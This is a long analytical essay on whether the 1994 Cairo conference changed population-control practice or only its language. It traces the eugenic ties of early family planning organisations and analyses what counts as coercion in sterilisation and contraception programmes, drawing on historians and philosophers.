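# From population control to reproductive health: whether the 1994 Cairo reframing changed practice or only image

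## Population control, family planning and the question of what changed

Population control is policy that aims to lower the birth rate of a country or group for a social goal, regardless of what the people concerned want. From the 1950s to the early 1990s, a network of foundations, aid agencies and governments pursued it in Asia, Africa and Latin America, mostly by paying for contraception. In some countries, officials pressured or forced people into being sterilised. In September 1994, delegates from 179 governments met in Cairo at the International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) and adopted a Programme of Action that changed the stated purpose of population policy to the reproductive health and rights of individuals, above all women. Scholars and former officials still disagree about how much changed besides the vocabulary.

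### The terms, and one clinic

Family planning means services that let people prevent or space births. Most of the confusion in this subject arises because the same services can be used for population control, individual choice or both.

People who favour population control are usually neo-Malthusians, who believe that population growth causes poverty or environmental harm and that birth control should slow it. The term refers to Thomas Malthus, the English cleric who linked overpopulation to poverty in a 1798 essay. Eugenicists seek to improve a population's heredity by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. The same people sometimes held both views, but unlike neo-Malthusians, eugenicists may want more births, provided they are in families they consider desirable.

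In *Feminists and neo-Malthusians*, a history of the two movements' dealings in the United States, Hodgson and Watkins (1997) use "population control" for any movement that tries to change a population as a whole, including movements for more births. They credit feminists with making the word "control" imply coercion, so that hardly anyone now accepts the label. In the narrower sense at issue in the dispute over Cairo, population control need not involve force. If most women in a district already want fewer children, a government can disregard their wishes for years without its policy conflicting with them.

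A rural clinic might fit intrauterine devices (IUDs), small contraceptives that a nurse places in the womb and that work for years. When a woman with four children who wants no more leaves with an IUD, she has what she wanted, and so does a government that wants a lower birth rate. An observer could not tell from her visit which of the two the clinic was there to serve. The difference would show in how the clinic treated two other patients. One is newly married and wants a baby within the year. The other already has an IUD, is bleeding heavily and asks the nurse to remove it. If the district office has told the clinic to fit forty IUDs that month, the first woman is a missed opportunity and the second is a step backwards, so the nurse has a reason to persuade the first to accept an IUD and to delay removing the second's. If the clinic is there for its patients, the nurse wishes the first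 woman luck and removes the second woman's IUD, and both visits count as good work.

The forty IUDs are a client quota, a number of sterilisations or contraceptive users that a health worker, clinic or district has orders to deliver. A demographic goal is a figure that a government sets for the whole population. Both were common in the 1960s. In his 1967 article *Population Policy*, the sociologist Kingsley Davis cites Pakistan's demographic goal of lowering the birth rate from 50 to 40 per thousand by 1970. He also cites a progress report on South Korea that lists 2,200 full-time workers and a network of IUD quotas. The same report describes a Taiwanese programme that left women who wanted more children out of its target group, so a programme that counted devices could still take some account of what women wanted.

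Davis thought that family planning was too weak to control population growth. He argued that couples plan their own families, not the size of the nation. Contraception can at most prevent unwanted births, so if couples want four children, the population keeps growing. Whatever one makes of his politics, his point is useful because it shows that a birth-rate goal conflicts with individual choice when it requires people to have fewer children than they would without pressure.

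### From the birth control movement to Cairo and after

Margaret Sanger, who led the American campaign to legalise contraception, founded the American Birth Control League in 1921 and helped organise the first World Population Conference in Geneva in 1927. Hodgson and Watkins describe how women's suffrage organisations turned her down and she then found allies among neo-Malthusians and the far more influential eugenicists.

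Two of the organisations that later dominated the field date from 1952. John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council, which provides research and grants to countries developing population policies (Stevenson and Kähler 2023, *Population-control movement*). National birth control groups from Europe, North America and Asia formed the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), with headquarters in London. The two had different motives. Sinding (2016) writes in *Reflections on the changing nature of the population movement* that many in IPPF opposed taking any money from the population control establishment, because they expected the association to damage their own aim of giving women control over reproduction. In his account, the sums on offer soon made cooperation inevitable. Sinding is an insider who headed the population programme of the US government's aid agency in the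 1980s and IPPF from 2002 to 2006.

Much of that money came from governments. In 1959 President Eisenhower still held that birth control was no business of government, according to *Foundations of Fertility Policy*. But economists had begun to argue that large families used up the savings poor countries needed for investment, and the argument took hold in Washington. From 1965 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for population programmes abroad, and by Sinding's estimate it came to supply about half of all outside money in the field. In 1967 the United Nations set up a trust fund for population activities, which became the UN Population Fund (UNFPA). By 1976, family planning programmes had direct support from 95 of the 150 governments that the UN had classified.

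The Cairo programme reports that about 55 per cent of couples in developing regions used contraception by 1994, nearly five times the level of the 1960s, while average fertility fell from six or seven children per woman to three or four. Sinding reports a larger fall, to just over 2.5. Some of this change came from methods that no account now defends, including India's forced sterilisations of the mid-1970s and the penalties of China's one-child policy. Elsewhere, programmes paid people to accept sterilisation or long-acting contraception. At the UN's 1974 conference in Bucharest, socialist and newly independent states attacked the programmes as a Western design. American conservatives who opposed abortion joined the opposition to forced sterilisation, and by the late 1980s a women's health movement was strong enough to challenge population policy itself.

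The text agreed at Cairo in 1994 included most of what that movement had asked for, but the results were uneven. Many governments wrote the new language into law, but donors gave less than planned and AIDS drew money and attention away. The UN left family planning out of the Millennium Development Goals it drew up in 2000. Interest returned in 2012 with Family Planning 2020 (FP2020), a partnership of donors and governments that set out to add 120 million users of modern contraception in the world's poorest countries by 2020.

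### Reframing, reform and two verdicts

Reframing means giving a policy a new public justification and vocabulary, while reform means changing what the policy does to people. Either can happen without the other, and when they happen together, the new vocabulary may not reveal the reform. Hodgson and Watkins write that Sanger broke with the political left around 1917 and began to present birth control as a medical matter, partly to rid it of its sexual associations. She also argued that only the medical profession should distribute contraceptives, while her contemporary Mary Ware Dennett campaigned for unrestricted distribution of contraceptive information. Sanger's new justification therefore came with a restrictive change in policy. By contrast, when neo-Malthusians of the 1990s replaced "population control" with "population stabilization", the new term did not require clinics to change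 what they did.

The change in vocabulary matters. A book review published by the Gates Institute (2005) calls the disappearance of "population control" from official language more than symbolic. One reason may be that advocates for women can put pressure on a government by quoting its public declaration that the woman decides. PRB's *What Was Cairo?* (2004), a primer from the Population Reference Bureau, expected this sort of pressure from the citizens' groups that had begun monitoring international agreements. Judging whether it worked requires evidence from clinics and budgets.

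There are two opposed views on whether Cairo changed practice. Senderowicz and Nandagiri's *Thirty years of ‘strange bedmates’* (2025) argues that it changed the words and left much of the practice unchanged. They see the programme as a bargain in which advocates of population control gave up coercion, and feminists accepted lower fertility as a legitimate reason for family planning so long as use was voluntary. They compared the mission statements of organisations from the two camps and found that the language of rights and empowerment had become so uniform that it no longer showed what each organisation wanted. Many projects, they write, still aim to reduce births among poor women in Africa and South Asia.

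Sinding holds nearly the opposite view. In 1992 he proposed that programmes drop their quotas and aim to meet existing demand for contraception. Cairo went much further than he wanted, and he calls the years from 1994 to about 2008 dark ones for family planning, when services were cut back and birth rates in some places were level or rising slightly. Potts (2014), in *Getting family planning and population back on track*, agrees that the conference drew attention away from voluntary family planning, and he links falling budgets to a stall in fertility decline in countries such as Kenya. On this view, Cairo changed practice so much that women lost services they wanted.

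Neither side is neutral. Sinding is judging the decline of a field he helped to run, and Senderowicz and Nandagiri say openly that they offer a critical feminist reading rather than a systematic review. Their verdicts also conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different years. The decline Sinding describes ends around 2008, while the programmes that Senderowicz and Nandagiri examine most closely began in 2011 or later. Family planning could have shrunk after Cairo and then expanded again in a form similar to the old one.

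The two sides do disagree about FP2020. Potts welcomes it as a plan to give 120 million more women voluntary *access* to contraception. Senderowicz and Nandagiri quote the goal as 120 million additional *users*, and they see it as similar to the old quotas for "acceptors". The two versions of the goal differ because a woman who can get an implant but decides against it has access without being a user.

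### Five tests

If Cairo changed more than the language, the change should show in the stated aim, the rules that bind staff, funding, the treatment of clients, and redress for past harm.

The stated aim is the easiest part of a programme to change, so it should count least as evidence. A change of substance would mean that a government or donor no longer judged its programme by the birth rate, and would call it a success if women got what they wanted and fertility stayed the same. It would be only a change of image if the old goal survived under a milder name. Senderowicz and Nandagiri give "population dynamics" as an example of such a name. They quote USAID's website, which said that family planning helped reduce the effects of population dynamics on natural resources and state stability. The Cairo text is itself mixed on this point, since it accepts demographic goals as a legitimate part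 of government strategy.

Rules come closer to practice. The same paragraph of the Cairo programme says that governments should not impose those goals on family planning providers as targets or quotas for recruiting clients, and that "any form of coercion has no part to play". On payments, it only encourages governments to rely mostly on education and voluntary measures. These are all recommendations to states. The test is whether a state turned them into instructions that district officers had to obey, with checks and penalties. A national policy that praises free choice would fail this test if supervisors still asked each clinic for its monthly figures. PRB reports that by 1999 more than 40 countries had taken concrete policy steps towards universal reproductive health care, but the Guttmacher Institute, an American research body on reproductive health, found that few had committed the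 money and political effort to carry such policies out.

Funding figures can support either verdict. Donors gave an estimated $2.3 billion for reproductive health in 2003, according to El Feki (2004), in *The Birth of Reproductive Health*, when the Cairo target for them was $6.1 billion by 2005. The gap can be taken as proof that the promises were only words or, as Sinding took it at the time, that the new argument was real enough to drive away the field's old supporters, who had given money out of fear of a population explosion. Deciding between these readings would require detail about what the remaining money bought (contraceptives alone, or maternal care and treatment of infections as well) and whether anyone's pay or grant depended on the number of users. Donor figures also leave out most of the spending. Bulatao (1998), in *International Family Planning*, estimated that the countries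 running the programmes paid about 75 per cent of the cost.

The treatment of clients matters most but is the least well documented. Signed consent forms and counts of satisfied users are weak evidence, because a willing patient has the same experience under either kind of programme. The experiences of women who decline a method or want a device removed are more informative. Senderowicz and Nandagiri cite studies from several FP2020 countries in which providers were reluctant to remove contraceptive implants on request, and one from a country its author kept anonymous that links user targets to pressure and even coercion. These studies show that the problem persisted after Cairo, but not how common it is or whether it is rarer than it was in 1975.

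Even if these four tests show an improvement, the Cairo reframing may not have caused it. Birth rates had already fallen a long way by 1994, so a government that dropped its quotas afterwards may have needed them less. Countries where officials still wanted fewer births provide better evidence, whether they gave up the quotas or kept them.

Redress is for people whom later improvements in services cannot help. The Cairo programme's section on family planning urges governments to detect and prevent future abuses by managers and providers, but it does not mention the men and women whom earlier programmes had already sterilised. Compensation, prosecutions, opened archives, or an apology that states what the institution did and to whom would each be evidence of substance, because each places a burden on the institution. Taking a founder's name off a building demands little of the institution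 and does not benefit survivors unless further action follows.

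## What it means to say that population control had eugenic roots

Anti-abortion campaigners and academic historians both say that population control had eugenic roots, but they often mean different things. The claim can mean that eugenicists ran population organisations, that the two movements shared funding, that the theory behind population control came out of eugenics, or that programmes set out to reduce births among people their planners thought inferior. None of these follows from the others. For example, a eugenicist could run a clinic that gave every woman what she asked for, and a health officer with no interest in heredity could still try to reduce births among a minority.

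### Shared people

Frederick Osborn is the clearest case of a leader shared by the eugenics and population control movements. *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden 2006) describes how Osborn, a wealthy man who had taught himself about population, led the American Eugenics Society while it reorganised in the 1940s. In June 1952 he attended a meeting in Williamsburg, Virginia, to which John D. Rockefeller III had invited thirty-one scientists, demographers and birth control activists. The meeting led to the Population Council. Osborn became the Council's vice-president that year and served as its president from 1957 to 1959.

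The Council's draft charter shows how close the connection was. *Between Quality and Quantity* (Ramsden 2001), a report on the Council's archives and Rockefeller's papers, found that the draft Rockefeller submitted had an openly eugenic clause. It called on the Council to promote conditions in which parents of above-average intelligence, personality and affection would have larger families than other people, within every social and economic group. The wording came from the back cover of *Eugenical News*. Thomas Parran, a Catholic and former US surgeon general, asked who would decide which parents were above average in affection, and warned that readers could take the passage for Nazi master-race doctrine. He rewrote the clause, and the final charter referred to research on both the quantitative and the qualitative aspects of the American population, which still left eugenicists room to work.

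IPPF, the federation of national birth control groups, also had eugenicists among its leaders. *Seeing beyond the State* (Connelly, 2006) reports that Margaret Sanger, IPPF's first president, had come to see birth control as a duty for people she considered unfit, and thought states must intervene where necessary to stop them having children. In 1950 she called for the sterilisation of people with "dysgenic qualities of body and mind". But her health was failing by the time she took office, and the Margaret Sanger Papers Project's *Birth Control Organizations* names a core group who made the main decisions, including the British eugenicist C. P. Blacker, Elise Ottesen-Jensen of Sweden, Dhanvanthi Rama Rau of India and Vera Houghton of England.

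Blacker matters to the dispute because he thought eugenicists could pursue their aims without announcing them. He called this "crypto-eugenics", for which Connelly cites his letter to Dorothy Brush of 13 April 1956. Ramsden describes the policy as pursuing better heredity through organisations and policies that were not openly eugenic but were compatible with eugenic goals. Blacker also nearly came to blows with an American who wanted the word "population" in IPPF's name, because he expected it to put off supporters who cared about sexual education and reproductive rights. He and Osborn won wide agreement on the goal of bringing family planning to "those who need it most". Connelly points out that this left open whether those people felt the need themselves or someone else had decided it for them.

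Blacker was only one of the many people who built IPPF. *The Intimate Labour of Internationalism*, a study of its fieldworkers from 1952 to 1962, places them in a longer tradition of humanitarian work for mothers. The fieldworkers tried to hold the movement together by publishing stories of suffering and love in their newsletter, and they relied on women volunteers. We can't infer from a leader's private purpose what these women thought they were doing, or what they did for the people who came to them.

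### Shared money

Before the war, the Milbank Memorial Fund, a charity, paid for much of American demography, the statistical study of populations. Merchant (2021), in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, describes how the Fund sponsored the field's professional association, first journal and first graduate programme, at Princeton. The Fund wanted research that would help it spread birth control among the poor while encouraging large families in the white middle class. Osborn, one of its trustees, had persuaded it to support eugenically oriented research.

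Much of the money that historians have traced after 1952 went from population control to eugenics. The Population Council made regular grants to the American Eugenics Society while Osborn was president, and Ramsden found that it helped pay for the Society's conferences and its journal, *Eugenics Quarterly*. It gave $5,000 towards a 1957 symposium for geneticists and demographers, and $10,000 in 1964 for a pilot study in population genetics. Osborn had told Rockefeller that the Human Betterment Association of America was now quite respectable, and the association received one of the Council's larger grants, $50,000 in two parts, for a survey of doctors' opinions on contraception and sterilisation.

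These were small sums. In 1965 the Council raised its budget for genetics and population to $20,000. The next year the Ford Foundation alone spent $26.3 million on population, by Connelly's figures. Ramsden argues that the grants mattered more than their size suggests because they drew respected scientists into the American Eugenics Society. Dudley Kirk, who directed the Council's demographic division, was one of the Society's presidents in the 1960s. This is good evidence that the Council helped eugenics continue as a research subject, but it does little to show that eugenics paid for family planning in India or South Korea, where the money came from foundations and later from the US government.

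### From quality to quantity

Early twentieth-century writers on population were at least as interested in its "quality" as in its size. Merchant explains that they used "quality" to mean the proportion of a country's people who were white, native-born, educated, and middle-class or wealthy. By the mid-1930s most American demographers had dropped the ranking of European nationalities once used to justify immigration limits, but they still supported legal birth control as a means of eugenics.

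The participants at Williamsburg decided that growth in numbers was a more urgent problem than genetic quality. Marshall Balfour expressed a common view there when he said it was better to deal with quantity first, and perhaps move on to quality after making some headway. He said he was interested in genetic quality, but he saw little understanding of it in countries where, as he put it, life was cheap.

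Ramsden gives several reasons why demographers accepted this order. Educated Americans were having more children in the baby boom, so the old fear that the better-off were dying out had faded. Nazi race policy had made talk of quality dangerous to a scientist's reputation. Demographic transition theory also gave demographers a way to treat quantity and quality as separate problems. It holds that death rates fall as a country modernises and birth rates follow later, so the population grows quickly in between. Blacker divided the process into five stages and thought eugenics mattered only in the last ones, when social inequality had shrunk enough for differences in heredity to show. On this view, poor countries had a problem of numbers, while rich countries had, or would soon have, a problem of quality. Osborn repeated this argument in *This Crowded World*, a book he prepared with the Council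 in 1960.

Merchant instead traces the idea that the world already had too many people to Guy Irving Burch, a eugenicist who had coined the phrase "population explosion" in the 1930s. In a book published in 1945 and reissued in 1947, Burch proposed reducing births among the world's poor and non-white people, which he thought would also improve the quality of the population. In 1944 the Princeton demographers Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis, who would later criticise family planning as too weak, did not think growth itself was the problem. They blamed colonial governments and foreign companies, which had lowered death rates while holding back the industry that would have brought birth rates down. They recommended independence and development aid.

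Burch's readers spread the idea much more widely than he could. William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, Frederick's cousin, relied on him for the population arguments in their 1948 bestsellers. Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from the Dixie Cup, corresponded with him until Burch died in 1951. Moore then wrote *The Population Bomb*, a 1954 pamphlet telling American executives and diplomats that population growth abroad would lead to communism and nuclear war. Notestein and Davis had meanwhile changed their minds. Merchant thinks Notestein was probably responding to doubts at the Rockefeller Foundation, which had become the largest funder of his office at Princeton.

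The argument changed before it reached governments. Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, believed Moore's pamphlet but could not send it to the leaders of poor countries without offending them. He asked Notestein for one that appealed to their own interests, and Notestein answered that he had no evidence that rapid population growth prevented development. Black then arranged a grant to Princeton for a study. In 1958 Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover published a simulation of India's economy over thirty years. They assumed that households with fewer children would save more and that these savings would be invested. On these assumptions, halving the birth rate made income per head 40 per cent higher at the end of the period.

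That calculation does not involve heredity. A historian can trace its commissioning through Moore to a eugenicist, but its result is correct only if smaller families save and invest more. The claim of shared doctrine is therefore half true, because eugenicists did much to create the fear of overpopulation, but the argument that persuaded many governments was about savings.

Ramsden and Merchant differ on how much of the old programme survived. Merchant says that the Council extended the Milbank Fund's eugenic project to the whole world, and that Osborn provided the continuity. Ramsden limits his report to Western countries and finds eugenics there in a reduced form, mostly as research. Merchant makes the bolder claim, and much of her evidence is Osborn's career and the fact that the Council and the Fund both prescribed family planning as the cure for poverty. Showing that the overseas programmes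 were also choosing whose births to prevent would require records from those programmes.

### Programmes for people judged inferior

When planners discussed programs abroad, they mostly talked about numbers, though often with contempt. In a paper that Connelly quotes, Bernard Berelson, a president of the Council, described the people the movement had to reach as "illiterate and uninformed villagers". In that phrase he disparaged their competence but did not mention their genes. Not all the planners were American. Merchant notes that Indian economists such as Gyan Chand and Radhakamal Mukerjee had blamed overpopulation for India's poverty before independence, and India's leaders put family planning into the first five-year plan.

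The evidence is more troubling in the United States. In 1962 and 1963 the Council paid for a University of Chicago programme on large families with low incomes and little education, which used a mobile clinic, social workers and interviewers. The sociologist Donald Bogue, who ran it, said openly that he was using the city's slums as a laboratory for methods he could export. He wrote of reducing a flow of "incompetents" into the cities, and Ramsden makes clear that he meant mainly poor Black and Puerto Rican residents and others on welfare. From 1965 the Council also supported birth control for women who had just given birth in hospitals serving Harlem, East Harlem and the lower Bronx. Notestein told Rockefeller that this would reach poor and badly educated people without provoking a dispute about race.

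Even so, Ramsden warns against calling either programme eugenic or racist in motive. Bogue thought that high birth rates came from attitudes and social conditions, and he wanted to rid demography of biological explanations. But Ramsden also notes how closely Bogue's "incompetents" resembled the eugenicists' category of the "social problem group". Men and women in these neighbourhoods had good reason to distrust a programme whose sponsors had discussed how to avoid the subject of race. Yet many of them may have wanted what it offered. Bogue reported that poor Black women in the programme were taking up the pill eagerly, but a count of pills cannot show whether they had long wanted it or his staff had persuaded them.

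### Osborn's voluntary eugenics

Compulsory sterilisation laws allow officials to classify people as unfit and have them sterilised whether or not they consent. *The problem with reproductive freedom*, an article on the ethics of procreation, lists the forced sterilisation of people of colour and people labelled "feeble-minded" in the United States and Scandinavia among the practices of twentieth-century eugenics. Osborn wanted a eugenics in which officials did not make such decisions. In 1943 he welcomed the decline of eugenics that preached the genetic superiority of certain social classes, and he rejected Nazi policy because it favoured a racial type regardless of the qualities of individuals.

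Genetics had also weakened the case for compulsion. Many harmful genes are recessive, so a child has the condition only if both parents pass on the gene. Most carriers are healthy and look no different from anyone else. Ramsden explains that sterilising only people with visible defects would therefore do little to make such genes rarer.

Osborn proposed instead to make contraception widely available and to support parents with measures such as housing subsidies, day nurseries and maternal care. He expected that couples who could bring up children well would choose to have more, and that others would choose to have fewer. In 1953 he answered doubts about the genetics by arguing that even if heredity mattered less than he thought, more children would grow up in good homes, which everyone wanted.

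Critics who find the difference small can point out that Osborn still ranked parents. In 1958 he complained that careless people with large families were lowering the quality of the population in each generation, and he hoped that social and psychological pressure would shift births from one kind of family to another. Ramsden concludes that Osborn continued to treat social worth as a sign of genetic worth. The Council, on Osborn's advice, funded the Human Betterment Association, whose president described the people most in need of fertility control as irresponsible and as morons, and saw voluntary sterilisation as the only practical answer for them. A doctor who shared this opinion would probably not have taken a patient's refusal seriously.

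Osborn was also less committed to free choice when he considered other countries. He admired Sweden's population policy, including sterilisation laws that he regarded as voluntary, although *The problem with reproductive freedom* lists Scandinavia among the places with forced sterilisation. He told colleagues that some countries would turn to abortion and sterilisation and that "We must be prepared to accept very different approaches from our own." Blacker went further and thought that some governments might need "compulsory measures". Even *Defending eugenics*, which argues for eugenic policies, concedes that the line between coercive and non-coercive eugenics is not sharp, and it classes social norms as non-coercive.

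The difference was still large for the people affected, because they could walk out of the kind of clinic Osborn wanted but could not refuse under a compulsory law. His critics establish only that he asked people to consent to the method without telling them its purpose.

### The argument from origins

Some opponents of abortion use this history against present-day family planning. Cavanaugh-O'Keefe's *Introduction to Eugenics* (1995), a booklet from the American Life League, describes eugenics as the driving force of global population policy and of much else, including in vitro fertilisation and welfare reform. The Capital Research Center's *Birth of the Abortion Industrial Complex* (2022) says that eugenics "evolved into population control". The argument is that present programmes are suspect because eugenicists founded the movement and founders' aims persist in the institutions they leave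 behind.

The premise about founders depends partly on quotations, and some of the best known need correcting. People often attribute "More children from the fit, less from the unfit" to Margaret Sanger, but the line is not hers. Her grandson Alexander Sanger (2006), in *Eugenics, Race, and Margaret Sanger Revisited*, traces it to a 1919 editorial in the journal *American Medicine*. The mistake has spread beyond campaigners. A New York photography museum had the line on its wall in 2001 and removed it when he objected. He is not neutral, but readers can check the source he names. The correction does not clear his grandmother, whose 1950 remarks on sterilisation Connelly found in the papers of the British Eugenics Society.

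Blacker's "crypto-eugenics" is a harder case because some of the evidence is secondhand. Sutherland (2020), in *Burying Galton to Save Eugenics*, quotes a full proposal by Blacker that the Eugenics Society should pursue its ends by less obvious means, and a resolution of February 1960 to increase the Society's financial support for IPPF. Sutherland writes for a website that commemorates a doctor who fought the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes in court, and he presents modern abortion services as a continuation of eugenics. He does cite a source, an article by A. S. Parkes in the *Eugenics Review* of September 1968. Connelly and Ramsden support the word and the general idea, but the exact sentences and the resolution about money rest on Sutherland's transcription until someone compares it with the journal.

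*New Book Exposes Eugenics Mandate in Reproductive Rights Agenda*, the anti-abortion group C-Fam's account of a later book by Connelly, calls Blacker IPPF's first director general, whereas Connelly's own article calls him its administrative chairman. C-Fam also describes the Population Council as the centre that coordinated the UN, the foundations and IPPF. According to Connelly's article, the movement had no such centre. Its leaders deliberately spread decisions among many bodies and kept those bodies roughly coordinated by sitting on one another's boards.

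The corrected premise is that eugenicists were *among* the founders of population control. Connelly dates the first neo-Malthusian leagues to 1878, and Sanger based her early appeals on a woman's right to health and happiness. Rama Rau and Notestein were founders as much as Blacker and Osborn were.

Founders' aims persist in some institutions but not in others. They persisted for a while at the Population Council, where spending on genetics rose in the years after Osborn gave up the presidency and the 1965 annual report predicted that the subject would grow. *From preventive eugenics to slippery eugenics*, a study of Mexico, argues that eugenic ideas survived in bodies that took new names and carried on much as before, such as a society for child-rearing that became the Mexican Society of Paediatrics. But at the Population Association of America, which activists, including supporters of immigration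 restriction, helped found in the early 1930s, population scientists soon took over, according to *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?* Donors can also displace a founder's aims. By 1968 about 90 per cent of IPPF's money came from the United States, so officials in Washington may have influenced its programmes more than Blacker's old convictions did.

The argument's weakest part is the step to its conclusion. Rejecting a practice because of its origins, without examining what it is now, is the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes). *The problem with reproductive freedom* counts antenatal clinics, school health inspections and free school meals as part of the history of eugenics, alongside sterilisations. If eugenic origins were enough to condemn a programme, free school meals would have to end. Likewise, a woman who wants an IUD is no worse off because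 Osborn would have approved of her having one.

This objection defeats the argument if "suspect" means "probably wrong", but does less damage if it means "worth checking". Suppose two clinics in the same poor district hand out identical leaflets, and one was set up by a group that wanted the poor to have fewer children. An inspector who has time to visit only one clinic should choose that one. Origins are evidence about whom a programme is likely to target, and they count for more than usual here because some founders meant to keep quiet about their aims. Osborn wrote in 1968 that eugenic goals were most likely to be achieved under another name. So if a later mission statement omits eugenic language, or an organisation publicly disavows a founder, that is weak evidence that the aim has gone.

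It is easy to take this reply too far. If we treat eugenic language as proof of eugenics and its absence as proof of concealment, no finding could count against the charge. The founder's opinions also add little once better evidence is available. An inspector who has read a clinic's records and talked to its patients knows whom it recruits and what happens when they say no. Learning afterwards that the founder was a eugenicist should hardly change her assessment.

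In a 1954 memorandum, Osborn wrote that family planning in the United States needed a more complicated philosophy than simply lowering the birth rate, because some parents should have more children and others fewer. A eugenic programme therefore has to sort people, which population control need not do. Signs of such sorting include an authority that discourages births in one group while encouraging them in another, or a clinic that gives different advice to women who want the same number of children. If staff steer poor, disabled or minority women towards sterilisation and offer other women the pill, heredity or social worth is probably influencing their advice. In the Harlem case, a comparison with records from hospitals in richer districts could show whether new mothers there received the same offer and whether staff in both places accepted a refusal.

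The Wellcome Collection's catalogue lists seven files of Blacker's papers from 1956 to 1969 under the headings "Eugenics Society" and "IPPF and Eugenics". They could show whether crypto-eugenics affected where IPPF sent money and whom its clinics sought out in its early years, or was only a phrase in Blacker's letters. A programme without eugenic aims could still mistreat people, because client quotas give staff a reason to pressure patients whatever anyone believes about heredity.

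## What counts as coercion in a family planning programme

Kiener's *Coercion*, an article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Police who drag a man to an operating table are clearly coercing him. Most disputes about family planning concern less obvious cases, such as a woman who signs a form she cannot read, or a man who accepts a vasectomy because he will be paid a month's wage for it.

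Official definitions of coercion vary widely. *Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research in resource-limited settings* cites the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, which limits coercion to an open threat of harm made to secure compliance. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (Woskie and Roseman, 2025) describes a much broader definition in a 2014 statement by seven UN agencies on sterilisation, which treats financial incentives and misinformation as means of coercion alongside intimidation. Woskie and Roseman also count any invalid consent as coercion, including the consent of a woman who knows all the facts but has no other method to choose from.

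Their definition catches abuses that the Belmont wording misses, because a clinic can have a signed consent form from every patient without having told any of them that sterilisation is permanent. But it also counts a beating, a cash payment and a shortage of contraceptives as coercion. These need different remedies, so it is better to name them separately.

### From force to refusal

Physical force requires no decision from the patient, as when someone holds her down or a surgeon sterilises her while she is under anaesthetic for another operation. When officials use threats, the patient does decide, but only to avoid a harm that someone else controls. In family planning, the threatened harm was more often the loss of a ration card, a month's pay or a licence than violence.

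Patients may feel no pressure when staff deceive them. In a survey of four Indian states during the sterilisation campaign of 1976–77, Panandiker, Bishnoi and Sharma found that health workers quietly told hesitant clients that the operation could be reversed if they later wanted a child. Nobody explained how the operation worked or how it might affect their health. Sometimes the patient does not consent at all, as when a doctor fits an IUD during an examination without telling her.

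Payments leave the client free to refuse, at least formally. *Hidden in plain sight*, a review of research on coercion and long-acting contraceptives, lists housing for homeless families, bicycles, clothing and lottery tickets among the rewards that Indian programmes used. It also describes an American organisation that offered drug users $300 to accept sterilisation or contraception.

A client quota applies to staff and affects patients only through what staff do to meet it, so it is better described as a cause of coercion than as a form of it.

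Refusing to remove a contraceptive device can be coercive even if the woman freely chose it. A woman who asked for an implant in March has not agreed to keep it in November. She cannot take it out herself, so a nurse who refuses to remove it is continuing her contraception without her consent, even if the nurse makes no threat.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Modern discussion of threats and offers starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he accepts. Both definitions depend on a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. It can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen.

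Kiener gives Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with the usual course of events, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, which is never to be beaten or enslaved. Nozick thought the right baseline was the one the recipient preferred, so for him the proposal is a threat.

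Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the other standard reference, made entitlement more central. *Payment in challenge studies*, a paper on paying volunteers in medical research, says that under his test the proposal must leave the person worse off than he would otherwise be, and he must have no reasonable alternative to complying. Kiener puts the second condition in moral terms, as whether the victim is entitled to give in. A threat to break a man's window, for example, does not entitle him to kill someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that Wertheimer also allowed for several baselines, chosen according to what is in dispute.

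An official might tell a family that it will get subsidised grain only if the father has a vasectomy. This is a threat if the family already has a right to the grain, even if the official calls it a reward for small families. It is an offer if the grain is extra, on top of the ration. When a government makes the proposal, a moral baseline (what the family is entitled to) has an advantage over a baseline of what normally happens. After a few years of conditional rations, families would come to expect the condition, and the ration would start to look like a gift by the standard of what normally happens, even though their entitlement to it had not changed.

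Pressure is hard to distinguish from coercion where the state controls most of what people need. Gulhati (1977), in the World Bank staff paper *India's Population Policy*, notes that the Indian government was employer, creditor, landlord and the source of licences, permits and ration cards. He thought the difference between "civilized pressure" and coercion lost its practical importance when citizens had little recourse to the courts.

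Some philosophers argue that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman thought an offer was coercive when the person making it had also blocked the alternatives, for instance by offering a badly paid job while keeping the worker from finding another. In Joel Feinberg's example, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg counts this as coercion even though the millionaire did not cause the illness or the poverty. This seems right about the millionaire, but for aid it has the awkward implication that the poorer people are, the fewer offers anyone can make them without coercing them. Zimmerman's condition is often enough to judge a government, because governments affect whether labourers have other ways to earn.

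Undue inducement is distinct from coercion and does not require a threat. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, distinguish three worries about large payments for joining medical trials. The money might distort people's view of the risks, lead them to hide facts that would exclude them, or be irresistible to people who do not want to take part. The paper finds little support for the first worry, since experiments suggest that large payments do not have this effect and may make people more careful. It takes the third seriously, though it acknowledges that evidence is lacking, and provisionally suggests a limit of 100 euros on such incentives.

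One argument against limiting payments to participants in clinical trials does not apply to vasectomy camps. Critics of such limits say that an ethics committee has already rejected any trial with unreasonable risks, so no payment can tempt people into one. At a camp, the same operation is reasonable for a man who has finished his family and a grave loss for one who has not, and no committee can tell in advance which men are which.

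### A labourer and a teacher

Suppose a health worker offers a landless labourer a month's wage for a vasectomy. The sum is realistic. Gulhati reports that payments of about Rs 100 had become standard in states such as Tamil Nadu and Maharashtra, and in a 1970 survey he uses, families in the lowest income group had less than Rs 100 a month. If the labourer refuses, he keeps his work and his ration, so by Wertheimer's test the payment is an offer and he has not been coerced.

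Small changes to the story can change whether the offer is coercive. If the money is back pay the district already owes him, the health worker is threatening him. If the district closed its relief works to fill the camp, Zimmerman would say the offer is coercive because the officials who made it removed his alternative. If nobody has interfered but his child is ill and he cannot pay for medicine, Feinberg might call the offer coercive, but Wertheimer would not.

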